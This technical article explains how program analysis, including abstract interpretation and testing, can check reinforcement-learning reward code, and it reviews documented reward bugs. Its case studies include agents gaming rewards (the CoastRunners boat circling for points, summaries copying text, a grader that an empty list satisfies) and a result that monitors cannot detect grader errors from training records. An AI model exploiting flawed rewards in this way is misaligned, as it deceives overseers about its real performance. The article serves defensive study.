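# Program analysis of reward code: what tools can prove, find and miss

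## Reward programs and why no tool can decide everything about them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists the parts of the standard model: the possible states, the possible actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If one run of a policy yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and training searches for policies with a high expected return. The return does not include anything the designer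 wanted but did not express in the reward.

Designers usually write the reward function as an ordinary program. *Rewards*, a page in the manual of the robot-training library mjlab, describes a typical arrangement. Many copies of the simulated environment run in parallel, and each reward term is a function that returns a tensor, an array with one number per copy, at every step. A "reward manager" multiplies each term by a weight and adds up the results. In the manual's example, a term for staying alive has weight 1.0, so it rewards survival, and a term for the sum of squared joint forces has weight −0.0001, so it penalizes effort.

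In language model training, the reward program is a grader that takes the model's answer and returns a score. It may compare the answer with a known solution, or run code that the model wrote against a set of tests. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a service that OpenAI is now withdrawing, describes a grader that executes "arbitrary python code", in which the customer writes a function that receives the model's output and some reference data and returns a number. If the function crashes or returns an invalid number, the grade is 0. The code can run for up to two minutes, with 2 GB of memory and no network access. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* offers the same kind of Python grader and recommends using code rather than a model as judge where scoring must be deterministic. Learned models can also assign rewards, but according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this sort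 of training, designers have to watch a learned judge, whereas they can trust a checking program.

That trust is justified only as far as the program is correct. Other programs can examine a reward program because it has source code, and software engineers have built such tools for decades. Some read the code and calculate what it could do, while others run it on chosen inputs and check the results.

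### An example program

The following reward function is invented, but its terms are of the usual kinds.

```python
def reward(v, z, d, tau):
    return 2*v + (z > 0.8).float() + 0.1/d - 0.01*tau**2
```

| Input | Declared input range | What its term does |
|---|---|---|
| speed v | −3 to 3 | pays 2 per unit of forward speed |
| height z | 0 to 2 | pays 1 if the robot's body is above 0.8, otherwise 0 |
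| distance to goal d | 0 to 10 | pays more the closer the robot is |
| torque tau | −50 to 50 | charges for effort |

The declared input range is the set of values that an analysis may assume. The designer intends one property, a precise statement that a tool can check, which is that no single step gives a reward above 10. That limit seems generous, since an upright robot coasting at full speed one unit from the goal receives 6 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1.

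The property is nevertheless false. When the same robot is 0.01 from the goal, the third term alone is 10 and the total reward is 17. The input v = 3, z = 1, d = 0.01, tau = 0 is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails. At full speed, upright and with no torque, the reward exceeds 10 when d drops below 1/30. At d = 0 exactly, tensor arithmetic returns infinity, where plain Python would stop with an error. These are all extreme rewards, meaning rewards outside the bound the designer intended. Whether the simulator can ever place the robot that close to the goal depends on the environment and can't be determined from the code alone.

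A checkable property must also specify which value it bounds. By default, mjlab multiplies every term by the duration of a simulation step, so that episode totals stay comparable when the simulation frequency changes. The bound of 10 in the example applies before any such scaling. At 50 steps a second, the 17 that violates this bound would reach the training algorithm as 0.34.

### What no algorithm can decide

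School algebra is enough for the four-term example, but no tool can do the same for every reward program. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Rice stated the theorem for the set of values a program can produce, which for a reward program is the set of rewards it can return. The proof for the property in the example is short and follows the pattern that Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) use for a similar question in *Static Program Analysis*. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a reward program ever returns more than 10. Take any program J and write a reward program that runs J to its end and then returns 1000. If J halts, the reward program returns 1000, and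 if J runs forever, it never returns anything. The tool could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Turing had already proved no algorithm can do.

A time limit does not remove the problem in theory, even though a grader that OpenAI cuts off after two minutes cannot run forever. Møller and Schwartzbach show that the impossibility remains even if the tool only has to handle programs that halt on every input. A grader version of their construction runs J for as many steps as the answer has characters and returns 1000 if J has finished by then. This grader always stops, but some answer gets 1000 if and only if J halts, and no tool can decide that in general.

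Real machines also cap the length of the answer and the memory, and with all three caps the number of cases is finite. The theorem then no longer applies, but checking every case can take too long. In single precision, the usual format for such tensors, the four inputs of the example have about 5.6 × 10³⁶ combinations within their declared ranges. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 10²⁰ years. Even short programs can be hard to analyze. Møller and Schwartzbach give a program with no loops that reads three integers and reports whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether it could print "true" was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when a search that used over a million hours of computing time found three such numbers.

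Graders that execute a model's code come closest to the case the theorem describes, because their input is itself an arbitrary program. Most simulator rewards are much simpler. Rice allowed for simpler cases when he wrote, directly after restating the theorem in plain language, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### Ways round the theorem

By Rice's theorem, no tool can be automatic, always finish, accept every program and always answer yes or no correctly. Useful tools give up one of these properties. According to Cousot's lecture *Abstract interpretation* (2021), a tool may produce a wrong proof, handle only decidable cases, run out of time or memory, need human help, or end without a conclusion.

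A tool may answer "yes, definitely" or "maybe". Møller and Schwartzbach point out that a tool that always answered "maybe" would never be wrong, so all the engineering goes into answering "yes" as often as possible. In practice, tools that give these answers report each "maybe" as a warning. Some of these warnings are false alarms, meaning that the violation cannot occur.

An analysis is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never misses a violation of the property it checks. Møller and Schwartzbach note that people also call a testing tool sound if every error it reports is genuine, even if it misses others. From here on, "sound" has the first meaning, which is the one that matters for guarantees.

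Soundness comes from over-approximation. Write P for the set of inputs the analysis assumes and ⟦r⟧P for the set of results that program r can produce from them. Ascari, Bruni and colleagues (2023), in *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic*, express the two directions of approximation as set inclusions:

- A set Q over-approximates the program if ⟦r⟧P ⊆ Q. Everything the program can do is in Q, and Q may hold extra results that never happen.
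- A set Q under-approximates the program if Q ⊆ ⟦r⟧P. Everything in Q really happens, and Q may leave results out.

Suppose the designer declares that d is at least 0.1, so the example's rewards range from −30.99 to 8. An analysis that returned "between −50 and 9" would be an over-approximation, and it would prove that the reward never exceeds 10, because the interval includes every possible reward and nothing above 10. An analysis that returned "between −50 and 12" would also be correct, but it couldn't prove this property, and it would have to warn about rewards between 10 and 12 that no input produces. Now suppose that a thousand random runs gave rewards up to 7.3. Those values are an under-approximation. They refute the claim "never above 7" but don't prove "never above 10".

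Tools accept this loss of precision because rough calculations take less work. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, compares this to estimating a shopping bill. Four items cost $75.60 in all, and rounding each price up to the next ten dollars gives $90. That estimate is enough to show that $100 will cover the bill, but it gives a false alarm to a shopper with $80, who has to add more exactly. Cousot likewise advises refining the analysis, for instance for a particular field of application. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* states the trade-off in general terms. Over-approximation can raise false alarms but misses no violations, while under-approximation, which testing and symbolic bug-finders use, can miss violations but raises no false alarms.

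A bug-finder can report a region of bad inputs instead of a single one. In the logic of Ascari and colleagues, every starting state in such a region has at least one run that ends in the error. For the example with its original ranges, one such region is v of at least 2, z above 0.8, torque between −10 and 10, and d above 0 but no more than 0.01. Every input in it gets a reward of at least 4 + 1 + 10 − 1 = 14. The region is wide in speed and torque but very narrow in distance, so the programmer can learn more about the cause from it than from a single input.

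Another way to avoid undecidability is to restrict the program. OpenAI's guide includes a combined grader whose final score is a formula over the scores of other graders. The formula language has addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and eight functions such as min, exp and log. It has no loops, so every formula finishes after a fixed number of operations. The undecidability argument needs a program that can run another program, so it does not apply here. Restricting the inputs also helps. Raising the lower end of d from 0 to 0.1 turned a false property into a true one, but somebody has to justify the assumption that d is never below 0.1. Model checking explores every state of a finite model of the program. Its answers about the model are exact, as Urban's comparison of methods makes clear, but the model may not match the code. Model checking can also run out of memory before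 it answers.

In another method, a person guides the proof by supplying the ideas that no general algorithm can find, and a machine checks each step. Urban describes this method as extremely expressive and dependent on its user. Language models have begun to take over part of the person's work.

The remaining option is to let the tool be wrong, and Cousot gives the commercial analyser Coverity as an example. Such a tool reads the source as a sound one would but skips hard cases, so the absence of warnings proves nothing. It is still useful if it finds real bugs. Møller and Schwartzbach note that modern analysers for real languages often give up some soundness for precision and speed.

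*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) adds the runtime check, which tests a property on every execution while the program is in use. During training, the check compares each new reward from the simulator with the bound. It covers more cases than tests written beforehand, but it adds some running time and detects a violation only after it has happened.

| Kind of tool | Outcome | What one may conclude |
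|---|---|---|
| Sound analysis (over-approximation) | no warning | the property holds on every input in the declared range |
| | warning | the violation may be real or a false alarm; someone must look |
| Tests, search, symbolic bug-finders (under-approximation) | counterexample | the property is false on that input |
| | nothing found | nothing about the inputs it did not cover |
| Exact check of a restricted program or finite model | "holds" or a counterexample | either answer is final, for that program or model |
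| | out of time or memory | nothing |
| Proof guided by a person | the proof checker accepts | the property holds, for the program as formalised |
| | no proof yet | nothing; the property may be true and hard to prove |
| Unsound analysis | warning | a place to look |
| | no warning | nothing |
| Runtime check | fires | a step has just broken the bound |
| | silent | no step has broken it so far |

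Two entries in the table need care with reward code. A counterexample from a symbolic tool is conclusive only if the tool's arithmetic matches the machine's, so it makes sense to run the reward program on that input and check the result. "Every input in the declared range" includes inputs that the simulator may never produce and leaves out any that it produces outside that range.

### What a checked property leaves open

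Every conclusion in the table is about a stated property. No analysis of the code can show whether that property is what the designer wanted.

The example shows that a reward program can have no faulty line and still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the designer learns of the counterexample and replaces 0.1/d with 0.1/max(d, 0.1). The largest possible reward is now 8, a sound tool can prove the bound, and every warning goes away. A robot that stands upright on the goal gets 1 for its height and 1 for closeness, 2 in all. A robot that runs in circles at full speed, upright, ten units from the goal and with almost no torque, gets 6 + 1 + 0.01 = 7.01 at every step. If the designer wanted a robot that reaches the goal and stays there, the verified program gives more than three times as much reward for the wrong behaviour.

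Skalse and colleagues study the same gap in general. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values all three equally, but the reward counts only the attic. The reward is therefore higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. As a program, this reward has no faults. It never exceeds 1, never divides by anything and always halts. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. They concede that their definition is conservative, since it counts any pair of policies about which the two rewards disagree, including pairs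 that no training run would visit. Still, the result means that a designer cannot expect to certify a reward as safe to optimise by listing enough properties, unless the list amounts to the true reward.

A formal specification can also fail to capture what the user intended. Lahiri argues, from experience with AI-written code, that only the user can independently check a specification, because the intention exists only in the user's head. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it for any inputs. The corrected version requires that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. If a grader were built on the first version,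 a verifier could prove that it gives full reward to exactly the outputs that meet the specification, and a model could still earn full reward by always returning an empty list.

An automated method that tests the specification itself exposed that mistake. The method takes input–output pairs known to be correct, checks that the specification accepts them, then alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. It tests the specification only on the cases the examples cover. The examples come from someone who knows the right answers, so the test depends on that person's knowledge of what the user wants.

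*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a theorem to the same effect for graders. It studies training with a fixed program that accepts or rejects each answer, and assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer, so its only mistakes are accepting wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q), but training raises p whether or not q also rises. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 40%, correct answers fall from 54% to 48% even though the reward curve shows steady progress.

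Moya and colleagues show that a monitor can't reliably detect from the training record alone that a grader is accepting wrong answers, even if the record includes all prompts, answers, rewards, model parameters and gradients. They compare two worlds, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically, the two records have the same probability distribution, and any monitor raises an alarm equally often in both. By a similar argument, no monitor is guaranteed to label a given accepted answer correctly, and no adjustment based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without losing right ones.

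The paper is about training records, but its reasoning extends to program analysis. The grader's source code is the same in both worlds, so a tool that reads only the code must return the same report in both. The theorem is a worst case over every conceivable assignment of right and wrong, which matters in practice. An engineer who sees that a grader accepts any answer containing the digit 7 will know that something is wrong because they know what the question was, but that knowledge comes from outside the code. Moya and colleagues restore the ability to correct training by adding audits, in which somebody reveals the true label of some accepted answers.

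The practical question is then how best to use a person's attention. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a small controlled study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with the system as without it. The study did not include reward functions, but the same kind of question would apply to them. A designer of the example reward could quickly say whether a robot that runs in circles should earn more than one that stands on the goal.

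## Recorded defects in reward code

Public records of reward faults come mainly from researchers who describe their own mistakes and from shared environments whose maintainers publish their fixes. The best documented environments are a set of simulated robots that run on the physics engine MuJoCo and were first released in 2016 in OpenAI's library Gym. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor Gymnasium, estimates that "hundreds if not thousands" of papers have used them. When maintainers change how a robot's task behaves, they raise its version number, so Ant-v4 and Ant-v5 are the same four-legged robot with different code. Version 5 came out with Gymnasium 1.0.0 in October 2024 and corrected several rewards.

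### A bonus paid to fallen robots

Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives the reward for one step as

reward = healthy_reward + forward_reward − ctrl_cost − contact_cost

The terms add reward for staying healthy and moving forward, and subtract it for effort and hard impacts. The healthy bonus is 1 per step for Ant and, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, 5 per step for the two-legged Humanoid. "Healthy" mostly means the torso's height is within a set range, 0.2 to 1.0 for Ant and 1.0 to 2.0 for Humanoid. Before version 5, the code added the bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy.

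By default an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the robot wrongly received the bonus on at most one step per episode. A Humanoid that fell on its twentieth step received 100 points in bonuses instead of 95, while one that stayed up for the full 1,000 steps received nothing extra. The excess was therefore largest, as a share of the total, for untrained policies that fell almost at once. The Farama Foundation reports that the fix leads to faster learning but does not say by how much. The only training figure in its announcement, a 5–7% speed-up, is for a different change, which removed observation entries that were always zero.

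Version 4 dates from 2022, so the fault lasted at least two years. Training curves would not have exposed it, because ending the episode when the robot becomes unhealthy creates most of the same incentive as the bonus. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) explains this effect in a note on its experiments with two of these robots. Under this stopping rule, the total reward is almost a linear function of episode length, and any positive constant reward tracks the true reward nearly perfectly. A one-legged Hopper that received +1 per step would learn to hop forward, since it cannot stand still or hop backwards. The paper therefore reports results with the rule switched off.

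The same behaviour is not always a bug. CartPole, a simple balancing task in Gymnasium, also gives a reward of 1 on the step where the pole falls. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list an optional setting that removes this reward, but the default still includes it. Ant's reward counted as a bug because its documentation said that only a healthy robot would receive the bonus.

### A contact cost that was always zero

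The contact cost multiplies the sum of the squared contact forces by a small weight. In June 2019, a Gym user who ran Ant with random actions reported that the contact forces, which fill the last 84 of its 111 observation entries, were always zero although the robot was touching the ground (pratikac, 2019, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*). Other users saw the same in Humanoid and traced it to version 2.0 of MuJoCo. The reward was also wrong, because its contact cost used the same forces.

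A maintainer proposed staying with the older MuJoCo, but Gym's later instructions pointed users to a newer one. In February 2022, JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that all contact forces were zero over 10 million random steps. After a switch to the older engine, the forces reached both of their limits, −1 and 1, in a million steps.

Those limits allow an estimate of how much reward was missing. Ant's current documentation lists 78 force components, each clipped to between −1 and 1, and a weight of 0.0005, so the cost cannot exceed 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 per step, against a healthy bonus of 1. The loss of the forces from the observations may have mattered more, since the agent could no longer sense contact directly. Humanoid's documentation is inconsistent, so finding the maximum cost requires reading the code. The formula limits the squared force to 10 before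 applying a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the cost could never exceed 0.000005. The table of settings instead applies the limit of 10 to the cost itself, which could then be twice the healthy bonus.

Users in the discussion under pratikac's report asked whether published results could still be trusted. One answered that comparing scores across MuJoCo versions was pointless, but comparing algorithms on the same version was as valid as ever. Another worried that an algorithm might win on the new version and lose on the old one. Nobody in the thread tested this. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) lends the worry some support, finding that the choice of Hopper environment variant can drastically change how algorithms are judged, but it studies the choice of benchmark, not this fault.

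Version 4 made correct forces available again but left them out of Ant by default, both as observations and as a cost. The Gym documentation justified this with an experiment in which training with contact forces could perform worse. In December 2022 a contributor pointed out that the runs with and without contact forces had used different reward functions. The runs with contact forces also subtracted the contact cost, so the same behaviour would have scored lower in them. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* reproduces the exchange, in which a maintainer agreed that the justification was wrong. The maintainers first proposed a note in the documentation instead of a new version.

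A separate bug in Humanoid-v4 kept the contact cost at zero. Version 5 restored the cost in Humanoid and made it a standard part of Ant's reward. It also corrected Ant's log of the individual reward terms, where the entry for effort sometimes held the contact cost. That entry could have misled a user who checked the terms one by one to find the missing cost.

### The right formula at the wrong moment

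In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. With the continuing_task setting on, the episode continues after the robot arrives, and the goal moves to a new place. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics library, the code moved the goal before calculating the reward. When the robot arrived, the program therefore calculated the reward from the robot's distance to the new goal, which was far away. As a result, the reward was zero throughout the episode, even if the robot reached a goal.

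These environments joined the library in January 2023 and the fix came in September 2023, so the fault lasted at most eight months. It would have prevented learning in this setting, because if every reward is zero, every policy has the same return and a learning algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. A user would see only an agent that failed to learn, which is also common when the reward is correct but rare. The same release also fixed a missing scale factor that had allowed the robot to start an episode in a state that should already have ended it.

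Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target, had a milder version of the same problem. Until version 5, according to the Farama Foundation's list of changes, the two distance terms used the state before the physics step instead of the state after it. Each action therefore received the distance reward for the previous action, and the distance reward never reflected the last action in an episode. Under MuJoCo 3 and later, the object was also lighter than air, a fault that no analysis of the reward code could find.

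### A flipped sign

The fault with the most striking effect on training comes from a language model. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a chosen style, such as positive sentiment. The reward came from a model of human ratings, with a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. If r is the predicted rating and KL measures how far the trained model has moved from the original one, training maximises

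r − β·KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then gives each text a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/β), where ρ is its probability under the original model. It writes the kind of text the original model would write, but favours what people rate highly.

A code refactor flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They describe a model that optimised for negative sentiment while its language stayed natural, which is what maximising −r − β·KL would produce. The optimal policy for that objective is proportional to ρ·e^(−r/β), which favours fluent text that people rate very badly. Because the instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, the model soon produced nothing else.

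The fault lasted for one training run. The researchers were asleep and noticed it only when the run had finished. They suggest that any of the human raters could have halted the run if they had had a mechanism like the cord that lets workers stop a Toyota production line. A check of the reward's range would probably have missed the bug, because if ratings run from −5 to 5, flipped ratings do too. Comparing the rewards for two texts, one clearly better than the other, would have caught it at once.

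### Correct code with the wrong objective

The same project also had a failure that was not caused by a bug. The code correctly optimised the raters' preferences, but the researchers did not share those preferences. When trained to summarise news articles, the model learned to copy whole sentences. Only 2.5% of its sentences did not appear in the article, compared with 96.7% in human-written reference summaries. The raters' instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers also suspect that raters working quickly picked the summaries that copied.

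The best-known case of this sort comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, on which OpenAI trained an agent. OpenAI assumed that the game's score would reflect how well a player raced, but the score came from hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The agent caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. The fault was obvious to anyone who watched it play.

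Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, meaning an extra payment along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Such payments can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". That condition is precise. The designer assigns a number Φ to every state, and a move from state s to state s′ pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is again the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted payments cancel in pairs and leave only

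γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

Under potential-based shaping without discounting, a boat that returns to its starting state gains no shaping reward, however many laps it makes. The CoastRunners targets gave reward again on every lap. A designer who knew about this condition could have stated it as a property and checked it without foreseeing that the boat would circle in the lagoon.

### How much a tool has to know

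The cases differ in what a tool, or a person reading the code, would need in order to see the fault.

| What is needed | Cases | What gives the fault away |
|---|---|---|
| The code alone | healthy bonus in Ant and Humanoid | a bonus for being healthy that does not depend on health |
| | contact cost in Humanoid-v4 | a documented cost that is always zero |
| The code and a stated property | flipped sign, 2019 | "a text that people prefer gets a higher reward" |
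| | AntMaze | "arriving at the goal pays more than not arriving" |
| | Pusher | "the reward depends on the state after the action" |
| | zero contact forces in Ant-v2 and v3 | "the cost is above zero at some point while the robot stands"; needs the simulator |
| The designer's intention | CoastRunners | somebody has to know that the aim was to finish the race |
| | copied summaries | somebody has to know that copying was unwelcome |

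Code alone can only raise a suspicion of a defect. CartPole's reward is also constant, and its designers intended that. A term without an upper limit is another common reason for suspicion. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page defines a reward proportional to forward speed and gives no upper limit for that speed. A tool that assumed nothing about the physics would have to warn that the reward is unbounded, but the page's list of changes includes no correction to the reward formula.

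The zero contact forces had different causes in different versions. In Humanoid-v4 the environment's own code was at fault. In the older versions the reward formula was correct and the zeros came from the simulator, so a tool that read only the formula would have found nothing wrong. Running the environment and looking at the numbers was enough to find the zeros.

### Why these cases give no rates

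These reports can't show how common each kind of fault is, because they include only faults that somebody noticed. A boat going in circles or a model that writes only explicit text is easy to notice, but someone probably had to read the code to find the fault that gave a bonus for one step too many in each episode. Faults that are this hard to notice may be far more common than the reports suggest.

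The record also doesn't include how many reward programs were checked, so it can't be used to estimate a defect rate. That would require choosing a set of programs in advance, checking all of them and counting the correct ones too. The absence of a reward fix for Half Cheetah may mean that its reward was correct or that nobody found the error. A reward program that one team writes for one project gets less scrutiny than a popular environment. It may have more faults and is less likely to have a public list of them. The effect of the defects on training is also mostly unmeasured. The claim of faster learning for the healthy bonus comes without a number, and the experiment on Ant's contact cost changed two things at once.

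## Proving the range of a reward with abstract interpretation

A tool can prove that a reward never exceeds a bound without running the reward program on any specific input. The usual method is abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The tool steps through the program as a computer would, but each variable holds a description of many possible values instead of one value. For the speed v in the example program, the description could be the interval [−3, 3]. The kind of description a tool uses, such as intervals, is called its abstract domain.

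For each operation, the tool has a rule that takes descriptions of the inputs and returns a description of the result. A rule is sound if its result covers everything the real operation could produce. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, write this condition as

op(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(op♯(a))

where a is a description, γ(a) is the set of values it stands for, op is the real operation and op♯ is the tool's rule. If every rule meets this condition, the final description is an over-approximation of the rewards the program can return.

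### The example with intervals

The rules for intervals are short:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- 1/[a, b] = [1/b, 1/a], if a is above 0

A real tool also rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, which the figures below leave out. Applied to the example program with its original input ranges, the rules give:

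| Expression | Interval |
|---|---|
| 2*v | [−6, 6] |
| (z > 0.8).float() | [0, 1] |
| 0.1/d | [0.01, ∞] |
| 0.01*tau**2 | [0, 25] |
| whole reward | [−30.99, ∞] |

The term 0.1/d has no upper bound because d can be 0, so the total has none either. The warning is correct, and the table shows which term caused it.

If the designer replaces d with max(d, 0.05), the new denominator lies in [0.05, 10], the closeness term lies in [0.01, 2], and the whole reward lies in [−30.99, 9]. This proves that the reward is never above 10. The interval is also exact because each input appears only once in the formula. An upright robot that passes through the goal at full speed with no torque gets 9, and a fallen robot that moves backwards at full speed and full torque, ten units from the goal, gets −30.99.

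The result changes if the programmer writes tau*tau instead of tau**2. A tool with a rule for squares returns [0, 2500] for tau**2. For tau*tau, the product rule multiplies [−50, 50] by [−50, 50] and returns [−2500, 2500], because it also covers 50 × −50, which cannot occur when both factors are the same number. After the weight and the minus sign, the effort term lies in [−25, 25] instead of [−25, 0], and the upper bound of the reward rises from 9 to 34. The tool then falsely warns that the reward may exceed 10.

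*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) describes the same loss in X − 0.2X. With X between 0 and 1, the interval rules return [−0.2, 1], but the true range is [0, 0.8]. The paper's analyser simplifies the expression to 0.8X before applying the rules. This simplification works for sums and multiples but not for products such as tau*tau. For tau*tau, the tool can split the range of tau at zero. The product rule then gives [0, 2500] for each half, so the total is exact again.

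### Branches and loops

When a program reaches an `if` and the tool can't tell which way it goes, the tool analyses both branches. Afterwards it joins the two results into one description that covers both. The join can introduce combinations that neither branch allows, as in this reward:

```python
if arrived:
    weight, bonus = 0, 8
else:
    weight, bonus = 2, 0
reward = weight*v + bonus
```

The true reward is 8 on arrival and between −6 and 6 otherwise. After the join, the weight lies in [0, 2] and the bonus in [0, 8], but the tool has no record that a high bonus goes with a weight of 0. The computed reward therefore lies in [−6, 14], which exceeds the limit of 10 and causes another false alarm. Blanchet and colleagues avoid this by delaying the join, so that the tool analyses the rest of the function once for each branch. Here that gives [8, 8] and [−6, 6], which join to [−6, 8]. The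 number of cases can double with every further `if`, so their analyser delays the join only in functions that the user selects.

Loops are harder. If a reward adds up the effort of twelve joints, the tool can simply go round twelve times. If nobody knows the number of rounds, the tool needs an invariant, meaning a description that holds at the start of every round. It can look for one by joining the results of round after round, but this may never end. A program that smooths its reward r with a running average shows the problem:

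avg = 0.9·avg + 0.1·r

With r in [−30.99, 9] and avg starting at 0, the interval for avg is [−3.10, 0.9] after one round and [−5.89, 1.71] after two. It keeps growing towards [−30.99, 9] but never reaches it. The Cousots' solution is widening. When a bound keeps moving, the tool replaces it with a much looser one and checks whether that one holds. The crudest version replaces it with infinity, which is sound but proves no bound on avg.

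Blanchet and colleagues widen in stages, through a list of thresholds. Suppose the list is ±1, ±10, ±100 and ±∞. After the first round the tool widens the interval to [−10, 1]. The next round gives [−12.10, 1.8], so the tool widens to [−100, 10]. Another round gives [−93.10, 9.9], which lies inside [−100, 10], so [−100, 10] is an invariant and the search ends. The average can therefore never exceed 10. Further rounds without widening, called narrowing, can tighten the interval while keeping it sound.

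If a reward includes 0.01 times the number of steps survived so far, a tool cannot bound it from the code alone, because the counter can increase forever. In the flight software that Blanchet and colleagues analysed, many of the false alarms were overflow warnings about counters. They added a domain that compares each counter with a hidden clock, and the user declares how long the system can run. For a simulator, the user would declare a limit on episode length. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the survival term cannot exceed 10.

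### When the inputs are related

Half Cheetah and similar simulated robots get their forward speed from two positions, one before the physics step and one after it:

v = (x1 − x0)/dt

Suppose positions lie in [−100, 100] and dt is 0.05 seconds. The interval for x1 − x0 is [−200, 200], and dividing by 0.05 gives speeds up to 4,000 in either direction. The bound is this large because the intervals include the case where the robot jumps from one end of the track to the other in a single step. If the reward adds 2 per unit of speed, the calculated upper bound for this term alone is 8,000.

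The octagon domain also records constraints on pairs of variables, of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* places it between intervals and the more precise polyhedra. If the tool has the constraint |x1 − x0| ≤ 0.15, the speed is at most 0.15/0.05 = 3. The reward code does not contain the number 0.15, so either the designer must declare and justify it or an analysis of the simulator must derive it.

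A zonotope expresses each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. If x0 = 100ε₁ and x1 = 100ε₁ + 0.15ε₂, then ε₁ cancels in the difference, which is 0.15ε₂, and the speed is again at most 3. Zonotopes also handle X − 0.2X exactly. They handle joins poorly because two zonotopes generally have no single tightest zonotope that covers both. Polyhedra allow any linear inequalities among any number of variables.

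| Domain | What it records | Speed from two positions | Cost for n variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a lower and an upper limit for each variable | up to 4,000 | proportional to n |
| Zonotopes | each variable as a sum of shared unknowns | up to 3, if the code or the user defines x1 as x0 plus a small step | n times the number of unknowns, which grows with non-linear operations |
| Octagons | limits on sums and differences of pairs | up to 3, given the constraint | n³ in time, n² in memory |
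| Polyhedra | any linear inequalities | up to 3, given the constraint | exponential in the worst case |

None of these domains handles tau*tau exactly without a special rule. Gomber and colleagues point out that existing libraries use hand-made approximations for such products, which are sound but often very loose.

They also found that a library's rules may not use a constraint that the domain can hold. In one example, x is at most 10, y lies between 1 and 11, and x is always at least 1 less than y. The program then sets x to x − y, so the new x can be at most −1. ELINA, a widely used library, saves time by calculating the result from the separate ranges of x and y, which gives an upper bound of 9. The same shortcut applied to x1 − x0 would still return 4,000 after the designer had declared the constraint. Their alternative starts from a set of sound answers and searches it for tighter ones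 for as long as the user allows. It reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

Analysis time matters less for reward code than for most programs. For a reward function with 20 variables, n³ is only 8,000. In *Static Analysis using Abstract Interpretation*, a set of slides on NASA's analyser IKOS, Arthaud recommends starting with intervals and moving to slower domains until the analysis takes too long. For a short reward function, that could mean going as far as polyhedra.

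### Astrée and the Airbus flight code

Astrée showed that a sound analysis of a large program can end with no false alarms. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, work on it began in Paris in November 2001. It checks C programs for errors such as division by zero, overflow and reading outside an array, and for violations of assertions the user writes, which could include "this reward is at most 10". In November 2003 Astrée proved that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contains no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and used 300 MB of memory.

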